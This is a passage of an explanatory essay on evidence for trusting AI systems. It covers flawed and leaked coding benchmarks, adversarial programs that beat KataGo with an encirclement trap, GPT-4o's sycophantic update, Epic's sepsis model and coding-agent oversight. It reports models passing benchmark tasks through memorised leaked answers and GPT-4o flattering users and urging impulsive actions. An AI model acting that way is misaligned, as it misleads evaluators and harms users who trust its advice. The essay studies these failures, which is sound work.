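This matters most when people act on the score, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. Each task gives the model a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source projects, along with the code as it was before anyone addressed it. To pass, the model must change the code so that it satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Frontier developers soon quoted their scores at almost every launch. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found such scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

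By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or flaws in the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

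In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details missing from the task description. One task asked for diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. Its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed, even if it worked. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. One task described a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three errors.

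These flaws should have made scores too low, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that option and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number.

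Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous half-year. Leaked answers could therefore explain a rise of that size, although older models may have passed some of the same tasks. The flaws also lower the score. If a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones, its score is 80%, but it has solved 369 of the other 418 tasks, or 88%. A buyer who sees "80%" can't tell that leaked answers raised the score while flawed tasks lowered it.

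Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. The 82 that OpenAI found mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. There was no reason to assume that the other 362 tasks were sound, because OpenAI had examined only tasks that models failed, and tests that accept bad solutions would mostly be among the tasks that models passed. Participants in the discussion before Challenger's launch had made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damage.

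In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* adds that many of the rejected changes did not work properly, so the maintainers weren't just objecting to style. METR cautions that the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and that the result does not show a fundamental limit on what they can do.

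### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. One day later, a programmer published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 of its tasks, on the forum LessWrong. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the original programmers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The benchmark's makers had copied the tests from before the correction, so a model had to implement the operator incorrectly to pass.

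On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation after five months.

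The best model's score of 80.3% should have raised suspicion by itself. It corresponds to 587 tasks, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. Models may also have found answers elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

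Simply reading the tests beside the task descriptions would clearly have exposed most of these faults. Leaks are harder for outsiders to detect because they don't know what a model was trained on, but OpenAI found them by prompting the models. The engineers who approved SWE-bench Verified in 2024 were looking for faulty tests and still missed dozens, so more care of the same kind might not have been enough.

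### Scrutiny of the tests themselves

These benchmarks were also audited because they were prominent. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified because scores had stalled near the top, and it examined the replacement sooner after endorsing it than it had examined Verified. Better models also helped because they can read thousands of tests cheaply. Both the LessWrong audit and OpenAI's second audit relied on them.

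Academic criticism of benchmarks has grown as well, so success did not simply end scrutiny. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives benchmark builders eight recommendations, including defining the ability they want to measure, preparing for leaks and studying models' errors. In October 2026 Hardt published a textbook, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, on why benchmarks work and when they stop working.

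But most of these efforts examine the test rather than how the model works. A benchmark with no faulty items and no leaks would give a more trustworthy accuracy figure, but researchers could still know nothing about how the model achieved it. An audit also takes months, while a developer can switch to another benchmark at the next launch. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) counts 231 benchmarks that developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025, and argues that these benchmarks serve more to market the models than to measure them consistently.

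Ganhotra wants developers to publish an audit trail with every score, covering what reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require, any steps taken to prevent leaks, and a second score on the cleanest tasks. Current practice falls well short of this. OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. When it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. In the same announcement, OpenAI also reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark that nobody outside the company can inspect.

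## KataGo and GPT-4o: strong results that hid a fault

KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs could beat. Wins at Go should be better evidence of ability than a coding benchmark score, because Go has no answer key that could be faulty or leak into training data, yet nobody seems to have known of KataGo's fault until researchers looked for one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after good results in tests and a user trial, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. In that case, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was wrong.

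### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

David Wu's Go program KataGo, published in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and how likely each player is to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and more search makes the program stronger. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and professionals use it to analyse games.

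Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. To plan ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

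The first adversary beat KataGo's network, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. The researchers added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness.

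### The encircled group

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty crossing next to it. Each player tries to surround territory while keeping their own groups safe.

The new adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring but misses many chances to do so, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary eventually captures the whole ring, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

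With 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the encirclement himself. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He even won after giving a KataGo program a nine-stone head start, with which a human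 professional would beat practically anyone. Other players used encirclement against several other top Go programs, so the fault was not unique to KataGo.

### Why years of wins did not expose it

KataGo had been in public use for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault. If an encirclement arises in a share *q* of games and KataGo then loses with probability *L*, it loses *q* × *L* of its games this way. Suppose ordinary opponents produce one encirclement in 100,000 games. Even if KataGo lost every time, 10,000 games would have only about a 10% chance of including such a loss. An opponent who aims for the encirclement raises *q* from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1. The 3/*n* rule doesn't cover this case, because it applies only if future opponents play like past ones.

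Stronger opponents would probably not have exposed KataGo's fault, because the adversary's strategy is so bad against a competent human that a good player had no reason to try it.

KataGo's training had the same gap on a much larger scale. Its training site lists more than 106 million training games since November 2020. But both sides in self-play use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, neither side has a reason to attack the ring, and the games rarely reveal the mistake. The site also rates each new network only by its games against other KataGo networks, which, according to the site, may inflate the ratings slightly. A weakness that all the networks share would hardly affect their ratings.

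Matches against top professionals have the same limitation. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Go Magic, 2026) explains that he had a two-stone head start and extra time, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The organisers wanted to show that people can learn to play better with AI, so the match was another test of ordinary strength.

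### Repairs that stopped only the last attack

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with an encirclement under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps per move. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary used a slightly different encirclement to win almost half its games when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move.

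In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The first was to train an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds. The second was to replace KataGo's type of network, which builds up its assessment from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of encirclement attackers trained against each program.

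| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on encirclements | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

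The defences did make attacks harder. For example, a new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, no defended program was as robust as a human, and novices can easily learn to avoid the trap. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated fault in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which gave away two stones for no benefit and was then stopped from recapturing by a rule against repeating positions. An attacker that exploited this fault won 91% of games at 512 steps.

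Researchers still don't know exactly why the fault exists. Wu suggested that KataGo's network learned to judge whether a group was safe by a local method that fails on large rings, which would be a case of shortcut learning. But the transformer lost games too, which suggests that the patch-by-patch design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead.

But self-play probably isn't the whole explanation either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million human games. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, the attack had a 70% chance of success against the conventional network and a 24% chance against one that included transformer layers. The conventional network had the weakness even though it never trained through self-play, perhaps because human games seldom contain large encirclements.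 The 24% is encouraging, but it measures resistance to an old attack, and KataGo had also resisted the old adversary until someone retrained that adversary. KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026, which made it stronger, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the change alone to remove the fault.

### An update that users liked

Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o might notice its sycophancy, so finding the fault took no special opponent. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in AI as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery or agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

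OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

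A small shift in weights can change which answer training favours. Say an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer has the higher weighted average as long as user approval has less than a third of the weight. Just above a third, the flattering answer scores higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. The update generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o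 for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model in sessions it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

### Why the numbers prevailed

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had good test results. It launched the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

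The user trial was less independent of training than it looked. It measured thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded, along with preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If people tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. KataGo's fault didn't help it win, but GPT-4o's flattery probably improved the results that led OpenAI to release it. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it wouldn't have shown why.

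The trial also captured immediate reactions better than later regrets. Someone may enjoy hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant and change their mind only after losing money. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also links the withdrawal to complaints. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem (Willison, 2025). ChatGPT's popularity brought rapid scrutiny, but only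 after the update had reached the public.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. The company decides for itself whether a concern is serious enough to block a launch, so the reform depends on its willingness to delay a model that users like.

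Flattery has since fallen on at least one measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI designed the test itself, and a low rate on those prompts does not rule out flattery in long personal conversations, where it may do more harm.

### Unseen and outweighed warnings

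Anyone who set up the right position could have seen KataGo's weakness, but apparently nobody had. At OpenAI, people did notice something, but the decision-makers gave more weight to other evidence. Like OpenAI's testers, the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch were uneasy but could not put a number on their concern. The normalization of deviance explains less about GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone had time to get used to the problem.

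Interpretability alone would probably not have found KataGo's fault. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on an encircled position and on one that differed by a single stone, and found that a few channels in one layer responded very differently. Training on encirclements changed the same channels. But they knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already beaten KataGo. Without that clue, a researcher would have had to pick out those few channels in a large network and guess which shapes they processed incorrectly. Interpretability may still help explain why retrained attackers keep succeeding, since playing more games alone is unlikely to do that.

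A simple test would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same 200 bad plans and counted how often each praised them. If the rate had risen from 20% to 40%, the difference would have been more than four standard errors, too large to put down to chance. Interpretability researchers might have looked for an internal sign of flattery instead, but they would first have had to decide to measure flattery, and by then they could have tested for it directly.

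It is harder to decide how much weight to give a vague objection. OpenAI has published the only detailed account of what its testers felt, and it doesn't say how often they feel the same about updates that turn out well. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers are uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that made testers uneasy would then have a 23% chance of a serious fault. Most such updates would be fine, so cancelling them all would be wasteful. But a 23% chance easily justifies delaying the launch for a few days while someone works out what feels wrong and tests for it.

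## Medical AI: whether accuracy is enough without explanation

Medicine has long had to decide how far to trust good results that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies patients' moods. If trials are enough to justify a drug, they might also justify an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow. This is probably the best argument for accepting a successful black box, but it requires that the system be tested, and hospitals often skipped that testing when they adopted a widely used AI tool for predicting sepsis.

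### The argument from results

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that people who demand explanations from medical AI hold it to a standard that medicine itself doesn't meet. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they understand nearly all the relevant causes, whereas doctors understand far fewer. Doctors also have to judge how a patient's age or other illnesses might change a treatment's effects, and often can't explain how they reached that judgement.

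London added that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Doctors who choose a less accurate diagnostic tool because they can follow its reasoning will miss some illnesses.

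He attached strict conditions. Regulators should limit each system to the tasks it has been validated for, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers should test it on data from varied settings, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals should keep auditing it as their patients and practices change. Trials like these would have shown that the Royal Navy's lime juice was a poor remedy for scurvy, even though nobody knew about vitamin C. They would also address much of the concern about health care behind Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy.

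The philosopher Juan Durán defends a more general version called computational reliabilism. It adapts the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can trust themselves to count small numbers without a theory of why counting works. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Nico Formanek apply this to computer simulations and name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, expert knowledge, and a history of successful and unsuccessful uses. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the view to machine learning and holds that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, even if no one can show how it works.

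Computational reliabilism treats a track record as legitimate evidence, but someone still has to decide which process the record describes. A model may be reliable in one hospital's emergency department and unreliable on another's cancer ward. One good record is enough for every buyer if the process is the software alone, but each hospital needs its own if the process includes how a particular ward uses the software. Being right most of the time is also too weak a standard for rare conditions. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a program that never raises an alarm is still correct for 97% of patients.

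### Rudin's reply and the asthma rule

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and understanding. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, readable models often perform about as well as complex ones. Rudin also opposes adding a separate explanation to a black box. Such an explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which those are. Her claim about accuracy is harder to defend for scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

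*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example of what a readable model can reveal. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. They compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives; guessing gives 0.5. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, reached 0.77.

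In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana describes a less accurate model with readable rules, which had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. When the team asked the doctors about this, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

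Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records learns that asthmatic patients die less often than others, so it recommends treating them at home, where their risk is four times as high. It correctly estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), but the hospital needed to know P(death | asthma, treatment at home). The model would still score well on an ordinary accuracy test, because the asthmatic patients in the test data received the same intensive care.

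The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns remained. They chose logistic regression, where they could correct it by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later used one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, to build a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus terms for ten pairs of features. Doctors can inspect each curve and delete or redraw it. In the model, asthma again lowered predicted risk, as did chest pain and chronic lung disease, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a more complex method. This supports Rudin, although the differences were small and the new comparison did not include a neural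 network.

London had a good answer to this example, which was that the model was right about deaths under standard practice and the mistake was to use it for a decision the data could not support. Caruana partly agrees. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he noted that such a model would suit a health insurer but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments. Someone could have spotted the problem by asking how hospitals had treated the patients in the data, but in the actual project, the doctors discussed it because they saw a strange rule. A clinical trial might also have exposed the fault, but only after researchers had sent asthmatic patients home.

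### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treated early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* counted 170 hospitals and other providers that had adopted it. The tool did not need FDA review, and nobody was formally monitoring its performance across hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of an investigation by the news site STAT, Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms.

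In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of these cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whom the alert might have helped.

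In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUROC figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore score well by predicting sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

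According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that found more evidence that the model relied on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers considered only predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. As in the pneumonia data, past treatment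 had made a model look more useful than it was.

Yet Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, which the pneumonia researchers had chosen because they could read it. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. If so, hospitals could have noticed that antibiotics contributed to the score, but many adopted it anyway. Rudin's remedy would not have been enough here without someone to read the model and question its inputs. Validating the model didn't require unusual access or skill, since Michigan's researchers used ordinary hospital records.

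### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the company said this definition had not existed when it developed the first model. That may be so, but experts published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before Epic released that first model.

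In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The new version of Epic's model did better than the old one at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were realistic this time, although the only source the researchers could cite for them was a Microsoft Teams meeting with the company. The table shows the new version's results with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

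| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. A buyer also could not choose by AUROC alone. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The researchers also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, since Epic advises against using such early scores. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all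 cases.

These sites were already using the alerts, which might have inflated the results. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do so. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old version had already been sending alerts.

Two other evaluations avoided this problem by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did so at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham before deciding whether to use the model. Over 198,494 visits, its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis was used. Restricting the test to predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics made little or no difference,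 so the new version seems much less dependent on doctors' suspicions. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, the model flagged about a fifth of all visits, and 11% of those flagged involved sepsis.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays using a version of the model without local training. When they took each patient's highest score, as most evaluations do, the AUROC was 0.86. When they tested whether scores throughout the stay predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method overstates the model's performance partly because patients without sepsis tend to leave quickly, so the model has less time to raise false alarms about them. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce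 the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, perhaps because early false alarms blocked useful warnings later.

### Accurate alerts and better care

London also asked for trials of whether patients benefit, but evidence that Epic's model helps them is limited. Epic has cited falls in sepsis deaths of 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after they adopted the original version. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one published study that suggested the model improved outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. However, staff who are looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment is no better.

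Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which a warning flag and a message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises another trial, in which showing doctors septic-shock alerts made almost no difference, with the main treatment outcome at 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other. A hospital therefore needs to test the alert together with the staff who will respond to it. Readable models could still be justified within London's framework, because doctors who understand a tool may know better when to overrule it, and a trial could measure whether that benefit outweighs some loss of accuracy.

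### What the public and hospitals demand

The public seems to lean towards London's position. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. People wanted interpretable AI, especially when stakes were high and resources scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The juries favoured accuracy in health care, but valued explanation at least as highly in other settings.

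These findings support trading explanation for real accuracy, but they don't show that people would accept a vendor's estimate of that accuracy. Participants considered systems whose accuracy the researchers had specified, whereas hospitals that bought Epic's first model had a figure that did not hold up at Michigan. Patients may also want reasons, which an accuracy figure doesn't provide. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch worry that doctors may become obliged to follow highly accurate systems whose workings they cannot meaningfully understand. Doctors would then find it harder to discuss with patients why a recommendation suits them.

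Hospitals' own checking is uneven. A 2025 analysis of survey data by Paige Nong and colleagues, cited by Wong and colleagues, found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data, and that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have done so. Hospitals without the money or staff to check rely on results from places that may not resemble them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study, which found that the original Epic model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

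A model that tests well at a hospital can later become less reliable there. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from the original model jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Models still need checking after regulators clear them. Suchi Saria, whose company Bayesian Health worked with the FDA for years on a rival sepsis tool, called clearance "only the floor" (MedCity News, 2026). She has a commercial interest in higher standards, but London's argument leads to the same conclusion.

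Commercial adoption did not provide the validation that London's argument requires, but it gave outside researchers a strong reason to attempt it. Wong and colleagues justified their 2026 study partly by the number of hospitals using the new version. That number had reached 731 by August 2025, before any outside test across several health systems had appeared. By then the Michigan results on the original model had been public for four years, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using that model.

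## Coding agents: what users stop checking

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own records before relying on it, but someone who works with a coding agent makes dozens of smaller decisions about trust in an afternoon. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps of a task, such as running commands or editing files, and a wrong step can delete or publish data. Users can guard against this by approving each step before it happens, and they or their colleagues can read the finished code. In 2025 and 2026, people did less of both for each piece of work, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

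### From approving steps to stepping in

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had switched these prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users among people who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users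 had stopped approving every step and instead watched the agent and stepped in when something went wrong.

That is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months covered, so the experienced group consists of unusually heavy users who may have been different from the start. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% occurred when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

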